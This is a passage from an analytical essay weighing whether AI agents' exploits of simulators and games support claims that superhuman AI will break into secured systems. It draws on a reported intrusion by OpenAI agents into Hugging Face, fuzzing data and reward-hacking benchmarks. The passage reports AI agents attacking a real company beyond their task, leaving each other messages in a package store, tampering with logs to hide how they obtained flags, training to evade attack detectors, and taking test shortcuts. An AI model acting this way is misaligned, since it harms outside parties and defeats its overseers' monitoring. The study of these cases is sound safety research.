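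Hugging Face had invested in security. It restricted access to its source code at the network level, and the agents needed stolen credentials to get past that. Its monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious events, detected the intrusion. But the agents entered through the processing of uploaded data, where Hugging Face says AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The commentator Martin Alderson, quoted by Willison (2026), says the company has an enormous attack surface because so many of its services run models and code from strangers. A bank or a government network would not normally expose a similar attack surface to outsiders.

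The response was also slower than one would expect of a system built to withstand attack. According to Dubach, the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, beginning on a Saturday. The company later improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had not reliably arrived that quickly before.

OpenAI's research network is not a good example of a hardened system either. Many agents shared a login to one package store, and OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken the store over. OpenAI also has an interest in using the word "hardened", because a breach of strong defences is less embarrassing than one that somebody could have prevented by acting on an alert.

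OpenAI's statement is therefore too strong. Its agents used several zero-days to break into a live company that had real defences and was watching for intruders. But they got in where the company had to accept strangers' files, and exposed credentials helped them at several points. We can't tell from the incident how they would have fared against a system without such an entry point, run by people who stopped the test at the first alert.

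## The argument from these cases to superhuman hacking

The intrusion at Hugging Face involved the AI models of July 2026 and a company with real but uneven defences. The argument that some writers build on trained agents' exploits is about much abler AI and much better protected targets. It has four premises:

1. Weak optimizers have often found channels that their designers missed.
2. They could do so because a built system always does more than its designers have in mind.
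3. Secured systems are built systems too.
4. The power to find such channels grows with ability.

The conclusion is that a superhuman AI will find ways into well-designed systems.

The premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. A system can do thousands of things its designers never considered, and perhaps none of them lets an intruder in. An attacker's ability can also grow for a long time without becoming sufficient to breach a particular target. The argument therefore works only if usable openings are fairly common and attackers' ability grows faster than defenders' care. It also assumes that searching a simulator and attacking a guarded server require the same ability, and that a defended system is not too different from an undefended one.

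### Who has argued what

Hardly anyone states all four premises. Schneier came closest in 2021, in *When AIs Start Hacking*. He starts from simulations, including a football game in which an AI learned to kick the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to leave the goal empty to throw it in. He then extends the argument to tax codes and financial markets, reasoning that AIs try more kinds of solution than people do and lack the shared context that makes people dismiss some of them. If a set of rules has loopholes, he expects AIs to find them faster than tax authorities and regulators can respond. He says we have no idea whether they would find dozens or thousands in the US tax code.

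Schneier sets two limits on his argument. One is that someone must first formalize the rules, set a goal and arrange for feedback, a condition that the robot vacuum called into question. Schneier concludes that the vagueness of most human institutions protects them for now, and he worries more about systems that are precisely specified and almost entirely digital. This limit gives little reassurance about computer security, because software is already formal.

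The other limit is that defenders should gain in the long run. They can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before they release a product, so the dangerous period is the transition, while old and unchecked systems remain in use. One reader replied under the essay that companies barely check their software now and asked why that would change. Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, written after the Hugging Face intrusion, adds that newer models will attack software that older models wrote. A check before release can find only the flaws that the AI of the day can find, so defenders would keep their advantage only if they could go on checking with models about as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face could not do so in July, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help it analyse the attack, and it used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

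The genie in the title grants a wish in a way the wisher regrets. Schneier thinks AI will always be capable of this, because people never specify their goals completely. The comparison helps explain why an agent might attack something nobody asked it to attack, but it doesn't show whether the attack would succeed. It also fits the Hugging Face agents less well than he suggests. He writes that the model did not understand the difference between solving the test and stealing the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical.

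Manuel Araoz, who created a library of secure code for programs that hold cryptocurrency, argues mainly for premises 2 and 3. Writing as maraoz, in *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, he defines a vulnerability as a mismatch between what a programmer intends and what the program does. His examples include the tic-tac-toe network, the box-surfing seekers, and The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a program holding cryptocurrency. The DAO's developers wanted investors to be able to withdraw their own money, but did not foresee that a single transaction could trigger the withdrawal many times. In 2016 an attacker used this flaw to take about $50 million. A year later, a user took control of a shared piece of wallet software, apparently by accident, and destroyed it, which froze more than $150 million.

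These two losses are better evidence of unmodeled channels in secured systems than any simulator is, because the developers knew they were guarding money. But people found both flaws, so the losses are not evidence about AI. The definition is also too broad for questions about hacking, since it doesn't require a rule that somebody meant to enforce. Under this definition, maraoz can list a Google translation system that developed its own internal language, which surprised its makers but gave nobody unauthorized access. His conclusion is mostly that a superintelligence would itself be a program that does not behave as intended. In his one extended example of AI attackers, the attacking AI and the defending AI find it easier to fake the attacks together and collect their rewards.

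Nick Bostrom uses the evolved radio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, he argues that a superintelligence would be hard to isolate because programs have already found hardware solutions that looked unworkable, "like MacGyver", the television hero who improvises tools. It is easier to believe that an AI could escape a machine whose hardware it can already affect, as Bostrom claims, than that it could break into somebody else's.

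Bostrom's *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) also deals with hacking more directly, listing it with strategic planning and persuasion among the "cognitive superpowers" he thinks a superintelligence could have. If superintelligence means being far better than people at every intellectual task, then a superintelligence is far better at hacking by definition, and the radio example isn't needed to establish that. Whether this would be enough to get into the best-defended systems remains an open question.

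Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, relies less on past cases. He argues that an agent much more intelligent than its overseers will have options they cannot foresee, because foreseeing them all would take about as much intelligence as the agent has. This is false for ordinary tic-tac-toe, where a person can list every possible move, but plausible for a computer connected to networks, people and physical hardware. Even there, the argument shows only that nobody can rule out an unforeseen way in, not that a particular system has one.

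### Four conclusions of different strength

A game developer who commented on *When AIs Start Hacking* agreed that AIs are very good at finding holes in the rules of games, and recalled that two of them had won championships of a space-war game this way in 1981 and 1982. But the developer called it a sleight of hand to generalize from games to the real world. Whether that is fair depends on how far the generalization goes. People who say that AI finds ways in that nobody thought of may mean any of four things:

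- Agents exploit unhardened systems in ways the designers did not foresee.
- Capable agents find zero-days in production systems.
- Far abler agents break into high-assurance systems, whose builders have tried to prove, and not only to test, that certain attacks must fail.
- Those agents get in by attack classes that nobody has described.

Many cases show that the claim about unhardened systems is true. The claim about zero-days has been true since at least the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Nobody has reported an AI breaking into a high-assurance system, or inventing a new class of attack to do so.

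Either of the last two claims could also be true without the other. An AI could get into a high-assurance system with a stolen password, or through a familiar kind of flaw in a part that the proof did not cover. It could also discover a new attack class while working on an unprotected system. The claim about breaking in matters more to the owner of a bank or a power grid, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the method is new. The claim about new attack classes matters most to people who design defences, since they can prepare for a kind of attack they know about even when they cannot find every instance.

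### The cases as a sample

Nobody has the numbers to support the word "often" in Premise 1. The best-known collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, began with a call for stories on researchers' mailing lists. The organizers chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection. Only one of its four categories covers bugs in software or hardware. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues has 26 anecdotes, with six listed under weaknesses in the environment, including hide-and-seek and the evolved radio.

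Neither collection counts the experiments in which a search ran normally and found nothing odd. The 90 submissions could have come from 900 experiments, for example, a rate of one surprise in ten, or from 90,000, a rate of one in a thousand, and the collection is compatible with either. The same article concludes from the number and variety of its stories that surprise is common in the field, but it lacks the total number of experiments needed to calculate a rate.

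*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that researchers never published most of their unexpected results. A bug that an optimizer exploits usually gets in the way of the question the researcher wanted to answer, and scientific articles conventionally report only the final successful experiment. So a researcher who finds an exploit, fixes the simulator and starts again may leave no record of it. The paper proposes a survey of how often practitioners are surprised but does not carry one out.

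A few experiments show how often agents miss a flaw, because researchers repeated them with the flaw in place. The hide-and-seek agents learned to surf in three of seven versions of the arena, and one of three training runs on Q\*bert found the blinking platforms. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar result in Minecraft. An agent that had first learned from a wide range of human play discovered how to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and collected the reward. A version that had learned only from the opening minutes of human games did not develop this habit. These optimizers evidently often miss flaws, which makes them less impressive as hackers but also means that a more capable search could have found more.

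The stories also become more impressive as people retell them. The tic-tac-toe network won many games, but in maraoz's version it won every match, and a commenter on Schneier's essay remembered it as a Go program that always won. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes the evolved radio as emitting an oscillating signal picked up from nearby computers, but the signal was not a stable oscillation.

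Researchers helped the language model GPT-4 hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, though press reports in 2023 presented the model as acting on its own initiative. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the browser. The model's own contribution was to tell the worker that it had a vision impairment.

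A few well-documented exploits are enough to prove that weak optimizers can find channels their designers missed, regardless of how the collectors chose the cases. But we would need the missing numbers to estimate how likely an optimizer is to find a way into a particular system.

### Does abler search find more?

Showing that the power to find channels grows with ability requires comparing a weaker and a stronger optimizer in the same environment, so a single anecdote is not enough. Dharna and colleagues report one such comparison from the dungeon game NetHack. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and earlier methods often failed. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's knowledge of what progress in the game looks like to reward their agent for promising moves, and the agent succeeded 40 percent of the time.

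The agent stayed on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle. It looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees every monster change at random into other characters. Eventually a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. None of the earlier algorithms tested in this environment had found the trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the agent explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game.

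This is good evidence for premise 4, because the flaw was there for every method and only the search differed. But it is one case, and the explanation is the researchers' guess. The improvement was also that the search tried a wider range of things, which is only one part of what people mean by a more intelligent attacker.

Another case shows how easy it is to confuse ability with access. Google DeepMind's FunSearch has a language model write programs that attack a mathematical problem, and a separate evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had worked out where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered that memory to make the answer easier to match. An agent that can only move a joystick could not have done this, however capable it was. GenProg was much simpler than FunSearch, but its programs also ran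 on a real machine, and one of them deleted the files of correct outputs. Newer optimizers tend to have both more ability and more access to the computers they run on, so a trend toward more serious exploits does not show which of the two is responsible.

Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the more capable an optimizer becomes, the less its designers can rely on typical constraints. The six anecdotes in their section on environmental weaknesses don't show this, because they come from different environments and don't compare weaker optimizers with stronger ones. The NetHack case is better support, and it justifies the more modest claim they make about it, that nobody should assume an environment is free of exploits just because earlier methods found none.

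### How much the cases should change an estimate

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move someone's estimate. Let p be the probability that a person gave to a claim before hearing about the cases. Let a be the probability that such cases would turn up if the claim is true, and b the probability that they would turn up if it is false. The new probability is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

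These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose someone starts with p at 50 percent. If the cases are 95 percent likely when the claim is true and 5 percent likely when it is false, the estimate rises to 95 percent. If they are instead 90 percent likely when the claim is false, the estimate rises only to about 51 percent.

The cases are strong evidence for the claim about unhardened systems, as in the example with 95 and 5 percent, because there would be hardly any cases to collect if the designers of simulators, games and test machines usually foresaw everything their systems allowed. The cases are only weak evidence for the claims about high-assurance systems and new attack classes, as in the example with 95 and 90 percent, because simulated creatures would exploit bad physics whether or not those claims were true.

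OpenAI's agents found zero-days in Artifactory, which shows that agents can find them in production systems. Earlier evidence for this claim was weaker, because finding a rounding error in a physics simulator shows little about commercial software.

The figures for new attack classes may be slightly too pessimistic, because Thompson's circuit seems to have used an electrical effect related to the one behind the later Rowhammer attack. A search is perhaps a little more likely to stumble on such an effect if more capable AI will invent attack classes. But figures of 95 and 80 percent would still raise a 50 percent probability only to 54 percent.

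Most of these cases happened because nobody had built the environment to resist an opponent. Once a person knows that, the twentieth example adds almost nothing to the first few. Treating the cases as independent would make a long list seem like much stronger evidence than it is. With figures of 95 and 90 percent for each case, 55 independent cases would move someone from even odds to 95 percent, and Krakovna and colleagues had collected slightly more than that by 2020.

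The simulator cases are weak evidence for the claim about high-assurance systems, but they are not evidence against it. Someone who already thought the claim was 90 percent likely, perhaps because of Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's more general reasoning, would still think so after hearing about them. The cases therefore do almost nothing to resolve the disagreement about that claim.

### Measuring hacking ability directly

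People argued from simulated creatures partly because they had no better evidence. Until a few years ago, no AI could attack real software with any skill. Now some can, and testers can measure how well they do it, so the analogy may no longer be necessary.

The day after OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, Epoch AI argued that the details would have been hard to predict, but that nobody should have been surprised the models could carry out such an attack. Several independent tests had already shown that leading models could find flaws in real code and turn them into working break-ins. In ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits that would let a malicious website take over a visitor's browser, Anthropic's Mythos once produced an exploit that worked more reliably than the best earlier human attempts.

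The tests closest to the real event used AISI's simulated company networks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both took these over consistently and completely. AISI estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days. An attack of this length usually involves finding one weakness, using it to reach the next machine, and repeating the process from there, much as the agents did inside Hugging Face. The consistency is also new, since the Q\*bert agent's famous exploit usually failed.

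*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* warns, in connection with its own stories, about the hindsight bias that makes events seem predictable after they have happened. That bias could apply here too. But most of the results Epoch AI relies on come from tests of what the models could do, and those results do not depend on how the intrusion turned out, so its claim about ability holds up well. Epoch AI does not claim that the tests predicted the models' decision to attack a real company, which it treats as a separate and very important matter.

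The tests were less useful for looking further ahead. Epoch AI combines several of them into an index of hacking ability, on which Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol stood far above the earlier trend. Extending the trend line a year before would have given too low an estimate. Testers learned how good these models were by testing them, and they can't test a superhuman model that does not exist yet. The argument therefore still depends on Premise 4 to get from today's models to much more capable ones, although it now starts from agents that hack real software rather than agents that play Atari games.

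Measurements also cover some of the four claims better than others. They confirm that capable agents find zero-days, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Irregular's test. Phone makers put great effort into security, so the flaws Sol found in mobile devices may be the nearest thing to evidence about hardened targets. But Irregular did not name the products, and one flaw in a phone is often not enough to take it over. AISI's simulated networks, at least those in its July tests, had an intended way in, which a high-assurance system would not have. None of these results shows whether a model used a new kind of attack, because the tests score only whether an attack works.

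Schneier's view that defenders gain has some early support. Epoch AI believes the strongest models have so far helped computer security more than they have hurt it, and points to a large rise in the number of serious flaws that people have disclosed and repaired. It thinks the effect has been positive probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who can use the models for security work, and it expects more attacks if the same ability becomes widely available. The rise in disclosed flaws also supports premise 3, since each flaw was in software that somebody was using.

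The simulators and evolved circuits are therefore now almost redundant for estimating how well AI can hack. They are more useful for understanding why a capable agent would attack something outside its task, a question Epoch AI sets aside. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the intrusion as the natural result of two facts already known: AIs had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years, and they had recently become at least as good at hacking as the best humans. Hacking tests established the second fact, while the first goes back to Sims's creatures, which exploited their simulator without any notion of cheating.

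The old cases also point to parts of a system that a hacking test leaves out. A tester chooses a target and scores whether the agent gets into it. But Layzell had not thought of the computers across the room as part of his experiment, and OpenAI's staff had not thought of the package store as a place where agents could leave each other messages. The staff could have learned from a high score on ExploitGym that their agents were dangerous, but not that they should check what else the agents could write to.

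## How an agent's search compares with an attacker's

Given enough attempts, an agent in a simulator can find a bug by chance, without knowing what a bug is. A human attacker usually gets far fewer attempts but can study how the target works. Premise 4, that the power to find unmodeled channels grows with ability, could therefore mean that more capable attackers make more attempts or that they make better ones. The evidence for the second reading is much stronger.

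### How blind search finds a bug

A blind search finds a bug when random variation triggers it, the score rises, and training makes the behaviour that preceded the rise more frequent. Its success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose random play triggers a glitch in one episode in a million. In 100 million episodes, the glitch will appear about 100 times, and each appearance is a chance for training to reinforce it. If training then kept doubling the glitch's frequency, it would appear in nearly every episode after 20 doublings. A hundred million episodes is realistic, since the hide-and-seek agents played several times as many games before they learned to surf on boxes.

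Now suppose that an exploit takes five steps in a row, that random play gets each step right once in 100 tries, and that the score does not change until the last step. The chance of getting all five right in one episode is

(1/100)⁵ = 1/10,000,000,000

so 100 million episodes would produce the exploit 0.01 times on average. The search would almost certainly miss it.

If the score rises after each correct step, the same exploit becomes easy to find. The search needs about 100 tries to find each step and keeps the steps it has found, so about 500 tries are enough for all five. Thompson and Layzell rewarded partial success for this reason. Attackers also look for partial feedback. The timing leak in the online shop's login page would let them find a valid name first, instead of having to guess the name and password together.

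Language models can show a similar pattern without further training, if they remember earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests in which models played a series of text games that contained a hack. The models often needed several games, with both wins and losses, to find the hack. After using it once, a model almost always used it again.

### When failed attempts have a cost

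In a simulator, 500 failed tries cost only some computing time. On a live system, somebody may notice them. If the target notices 1 percent of tries, the chance that all 500 go unnoticed is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percent. By this arithmetic, a search that is trivial in a simulator would almost always give the attacker away.

An attacker can avoid most of this risk by practising on a copy. Anyone who can get the software or buy the same hardware can search it in private, reset it as often as needed, and then use only the successful sequence on the real target. If the attack takes five tries on the real target, the chance that all go unnoticed is about 95 percent. Detection therefore limits only the search of things the attacker cannot copy, such as the owner's passwords, settings, in-house programs and staff.

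The 1 percent figure is also based on the assumption that every try is equally noticeable. A monitor may catch probing within a few tries if it can recognize that kind of probing, but may otherwise miss all 500. Detection also limits the attacker only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June alert.

### A search for leaks in processors

In most of the older cases, agents found flaws that nobody had asked them to find and that did not matter outside the experiment. In *AutoCAT*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2022) instead trained an agent to look for a real security flaw. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When two programs share a cache, each can push the other's data out of it. An attacking program can sometimes work out which memory address the other program used by timing its own reads. This kind of leak, called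 a side channel, can reveal secret keys. Human experts have found most of the known cache attacks by hand.

Luo and colleagues turned the attack into a guessing game. The environment picks a secret address at random. The agent can read memory and see whether the read was fast or slow, let the victim program run, or guess the address. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and every other action loses 0.01 points. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) adds that each episode begins with a full reset, such as clearing the cache, and ends with a guess. As in a video game, the agent could therefore start over after each attempt and learn its score quickly.

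The researchers estimated how long a random search would take. Caches differ in how many places they have for a given piece of data, a number known as "ways". For a cache with N ways, a random search would find one example of a particular textbook attack in every M sequences, where

M = 2(N + 1)^(2N+1) / (N!)²

For a cache with eight ways, M is about 20 million sequences, or about 369 million steps. The trained agent settled on a working attack within about a million steps. M rises exponentially with the number of ways, so random search quickly becomes impractical for larger caches. For 12 ways, which some recent processors have, the formula gives about 1.6 trillion steps. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the estimate for random search counts only the textbook attack, while the agent could succeed with any attack that worked.

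This is good evidence for premise 4 if ability means making better attempts. The flaw was the same for both methods, and learning from earlier attempts cut the search by a factor of several hundred.

Luo and colleagues also trained agents on three Intel processor models. Within several hours the agents found attacks that guessed correctly at least 99.3 percent of the time. They didn't need to be told how the processor decides which data to discard, a rule that manufacturers rarely publish and can take a person up to 100 hours to work out. However, the attacking and victim programs ran in a single process on the same core, and an existing tool handled the measurements. The agents only had to find an attack sequence, which is one part of breaking into a computer.

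One of the sequences led to an attack that nobody had described. It combined two attacks that other researchers had published in 2020 and 2021, and sent data up to 71 percent faster than one of them on real processors. Luo and colleagues studied the agent's sequence, recognized which part was new, and built the general attack from that part. The attack belongs to a known class, cache-timing attacks, which go back to at least 2005. The agent could hardly have found a new class, because the researchers had given it only the actions that a cache-timing attack needs.

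The agent did find a channel that an earlier analysis had missed. One proposed defence lets a program lock its data into the cache, so that other programs cannot push it out. Researchers had earlier concluded from a formal analysis that this was secure when the two programs share no memory, but the analysis used a simplified model that left out the cache's record of recently used data. The victim's activity still changed that record, and the agent learned to read the change. Human researchers had already published the same attack. Training took about five times as long with the defence as without it, so the defence had some effect.

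Luo and colleagues also showed that a detection rate like the invented 1 percent can change. They trained a classifier to recognize cache attacks, and it caught the textbook attack 99.7 percent of the time and the agent's own attacks 71.5 percent of the time on average. When they penalized the agent during training for being caught, the detection rate fell to 0.3 percent. The agent had to work more slowly to avoid detection, but it was still slightly faster than the textbook attack.

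That agent practised against the defender's classifier, which a real attacker might not have. Cui et al. (2023), in *MACTA*, trained both attackers and detectors with reinforcement learning, and report that the attackers evaded a detector they had not trained against up to 99 percent of the time on average. An attacker may therefore not need a copy of the defender's detector, at least in a setting as narrow as cache timing.

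### Agents that test games

Game developers have also tried using trained agents to find bugs deliberately. The best-known system is probably Wuji, which combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) reports that Wuji sends agents with different goals to explore a game's states and unusual situations, and that its developers tested it on an unnamed online game. According to *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026), it looks for crashes, places where a player gets stuck, errors in the game's logic and unfair balance between players. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this approach from combat to moving around a game world, and includes a search for exploits.

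An agent used to test a game for bugs has to be rewarded for visiting new situations, not just for scoring points. An agent that plays for points learns to use a bug only if the bug raises its score. It learns to avoid a bug that crashes the game, and it gains no points by returning to one that only lets it walk through a wall. The bugs that game-playing agents exploit are therefore a small and unusual part of the bugs in a game.

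The tester also has to recognize a bug once the agent reaches it. A program can easily detect a crash, but it can't detect that a weapon is too strong or a wall should be solid unless someone has specified how the game is supposed to work. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* observes that most earlier work dealt with exploring games rather than detecting bugs in them. Attackers have less trouble with this, because they can usually tell when they have got in.

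Collections of anecdotes don't show how often a search finds bugs. Systematic tests could measure that rate, though only for games, if testers reported how many games they searched, for how long, and how many bugs they found in each, including the games where they found none.

*Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest* (2025) makes the point most relevant to premise 4, that testers trained by reinforcement learning cannot move to a new game without significant retraining. Practice makes such an agent better at one game without giving it a general ability to find bugs. The paper's own tester uses a language model and avoids most of that retraining. Its developers have an interest in the comparison, but the difference is real, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how games and programs work before it tests a particular one.

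### Why more attempts find few new bugs

Security researchers already use blind trial on a huge scale. They run fuzzers, which are programs that feed another program large numbers of randomly varied inputs and record which ones make it fail. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in other projects.

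Böhme and Falk ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time, to learn what more machines would add. From the recorded runs, they calculated that 512 machines would expose in under a minute the same flaws that one machine had exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But they also calculated that finding each additional flaw would require multiplying the number of machines, for example by two. Both results assume that the machines coordinate perfectly, so in practice the search would need more computing power.

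A simple model explains the result. If p_i is the probability that one random input triggers bug i, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. Most programs seem to have a few bugs that are easy to trigger and many that are extremely hard to trigger. Suppose, to take an invented case, that the easiest bug turns up once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the inputs then adds about one bug. A million inputs would find about 11 bugs and a billion would find about 21, so a thousand times as much computing would not quite double the total.

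This is a problem for premise 4 if ability means making more attempts. An attacker who runs the same search as the defender on far more machines gains surprisingly little. In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google fuzzes its software for a month on 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most about five more. Five unknown critical bugs could still be disastrous for Google, so the result is more about how much computing an attack takes than about how safe the target is.

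Under the same model, a program that nobody has searched still has most of its easy bugs, and a modest search will find many of them. Simulators and game environments had usually not been searched for bugs when an optimizer was first run on them. An optimizer's success there is therefore weak evidence of how many bugs the same search would find in a program that Google had been fuzzing for years.

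The exponential growth in computing applies to a given fuzzer, and several security specialists who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk said that a better fuzzer would change it. One pointed out that a fuzzer that follows the grammar of the input format can cover more of a program with a fraction of the computing. Böhme and Falk agree that progress should come from making fuzzers smarter rather than adding machines.

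How much a smarter search helps depends on which bugs it makes easier to find. In the invented case, a fuzzer that was a thousand times more likely to hit each rare bug would find about ten more bugs, the same gain as from running a thousand times as many inputs. Understanding the code helps far more if it makes the rarest bugs easy to find. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular eight-digit number. Random digits will match it about once in 100 million tries, but someone who reads the code can see the number and type it in.

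### Reading the code and sharing discoveries

Speedrunners, players who compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, have found exploits of this harder kind. Some of them also study a game's code and memory. In Super Mario World, they found that a player could use ordinary moves to place chosen values in the console's memory and then make the console run them as a program. In 2016, a player known as SethBling did this by hand and loaded a simple copy of another game, Flappy Bird, into the running console.

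Nobody seems to have reported a trained game agent doing anything comparable. The arithmetic of the five-step exploit suggests that a blind search is unlikely to find the method, because it requires a long series of exact actions that earn no points, so the score can't guide the search. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because researchers rarely ask them to take over the console. The speedrunners also had years to work on the game, shared their notes, and could practise on emulators that save and restore the game's state.

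Language-model agents can work more like the speedrunners. They can read source code and documentation, and use the result of each step to judge whether to continue. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could tell that a credential was useful without receiving points for collecting it. An agent that understands what it sees can judge its own progress in an environment that gives no score until the end.

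OpenAI's technical report describes an episode from 19 July that shows how much an attacker can gain by reading. Agents noticed that their machine's operating system had a recently disclosed flaw. They retrieved an existing exploit, adapted it to their machine, and used it to take full control. A blind search would have been very unlikely to find the same actions. But the agents did not discover the flaw, so the episode is evidence of skill at using published knowledge, not at finding flaws that every defender has missed.

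Sharing discoveries can matter as much as making them. In preliminary experiments, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that saved inputs which reached new parts of a program and used them as starting points for further search. With separate collections of saved inputs, the fuzzers did not do much better than 32 that saved none, but with a shared collection they covered much more of the program. The message board gave OpenAI's agents such a shared collection. In the five-step example, a shared record of which steps work would serve the same purpose as a score after each step, and no single agent would have to find all five.

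The agents' discoveries also outlasted the resets between attempts. In another run on 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store, including code for forging credentials, and used it to regain administrator access. Each new agent started in a fresh sandbox, but nobody had cleared everything out of the store, so agents could save discoveries there for later agents to use. In an ordinary simulator, only the trained policy carries over between episodes, so a lucky discovery can be lost unless training reinforces it.

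### Whether abler agents exploit more

Many recent studies measure how often agents use an exploit rather than whether they can find one. That rate depends on an agent's training and on how badly it needs a shortcut, so these studies are only indirect evidence for premise 4.

An early example is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan and colleagues. They wrote nine deliberately flawed reward functions for four environments, including traffic control, then trained agents of different capacities on the flawed rewards and scored them by the true ones. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the behaviour changed abruptly once capacity passed a certain point. If this also happened with software flaws, tests on weaker agents might give little warning of what stronger agents would do. But the flaws in this study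 were in the goals, as in the boat race. A typical one gave the wrong weight to commuting time compared with smooth driving. The agents became better at pursuing a bad goal, which does not require breaking into a system.

OpenAI's review of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion is more relevant here because it covers real infrastructure. OpenAI found that cheating and probing rose during training. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. In the later hacking tests, agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

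The rise during training may have occurred because the models got better at finding openings, or because they looked for them more often after training had rewarded this. OpenAI's measurements don't separate the two causes. One finding suggests that the agents were inclined to try more than they had the skill to do. Some tried to hide how they had obtained a flag by tampering with their own outputs or message logs, but none of the attempts that OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

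Other studies compare different models on the same tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a series of practical jobs, such as searching logs or repairing data files. An honest solution was available for each job, and so were shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file that belonged to the scoring program. The benchmark also had harder versions of the jobs, with the same shortcuts but more work for an honest solver. These are the results for five of the models:

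| Model | Jobs solved | Shortcuts used, standard jobs | Shortcuts used, harder jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Of the two most successful models, Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard jobs, while o3 took them in about one of every eight or nine attempts. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and shortcuts is only about 0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

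Training explains more of the variation. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same basic design and learned from the same text, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero almost entirely by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used shortcuts about 23 times as often as DeepSeek-V3 but solved only slightly more of the jobs. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the increase. It does show that models with similar measured ability can differ greatly in how often they use exploits.

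*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also found that model size made little difference. The language models were trained in AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid-based games that separate the reward an agent can see from a hidden measure of safety. They learned to raise the visible reward without improving the hidden measure, and larger models did the same. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models, so the result may not hold for those.

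*SpecBench* (2026) even reports that stronger models hack less. It gives coding agents long programming tasks with tests they can see, then checks their work with hidden tests. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The benchmark measures reward hacking by the gap between the two scores, which was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had some gap. It judged strength by a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a crude measure of programming skill.

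This result weakens premise 4 less than it seems to. A model that is weak at programming may write code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones because it cannot do any better, while a stronger model can solve the whole task and does not need a shortcut. The smaller gap therefore does not show that stronger models would be worse at finding a shortcut if they needed one.

The harder jobs in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* support this reading. All 13 models took shortcuts more often when honest work became harder. They include two Claude models that had taken none before, though neither of those two increases was large enough to be reliable on its own. More capable models will be able to do more jobs honestly, but developers also give them harder jobs, and sometimes impossible ones, as in ExploitGym.

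## How a training environment compares with a defended system

Whether a search for exploits succeeds depends on the target as well as the attacker's ability. Premise 2 is that a built system always does more than its designers have in mind, and premise 3 is that secured systems are built systems too. Both could be true of a bank's server without the extra behaviour helping anyone break in. How much of that behaviour an intruder can use depends on how people build and maintain the system, which differs greatly between simulators and secured systems.

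### What the owners of secured systems do differently

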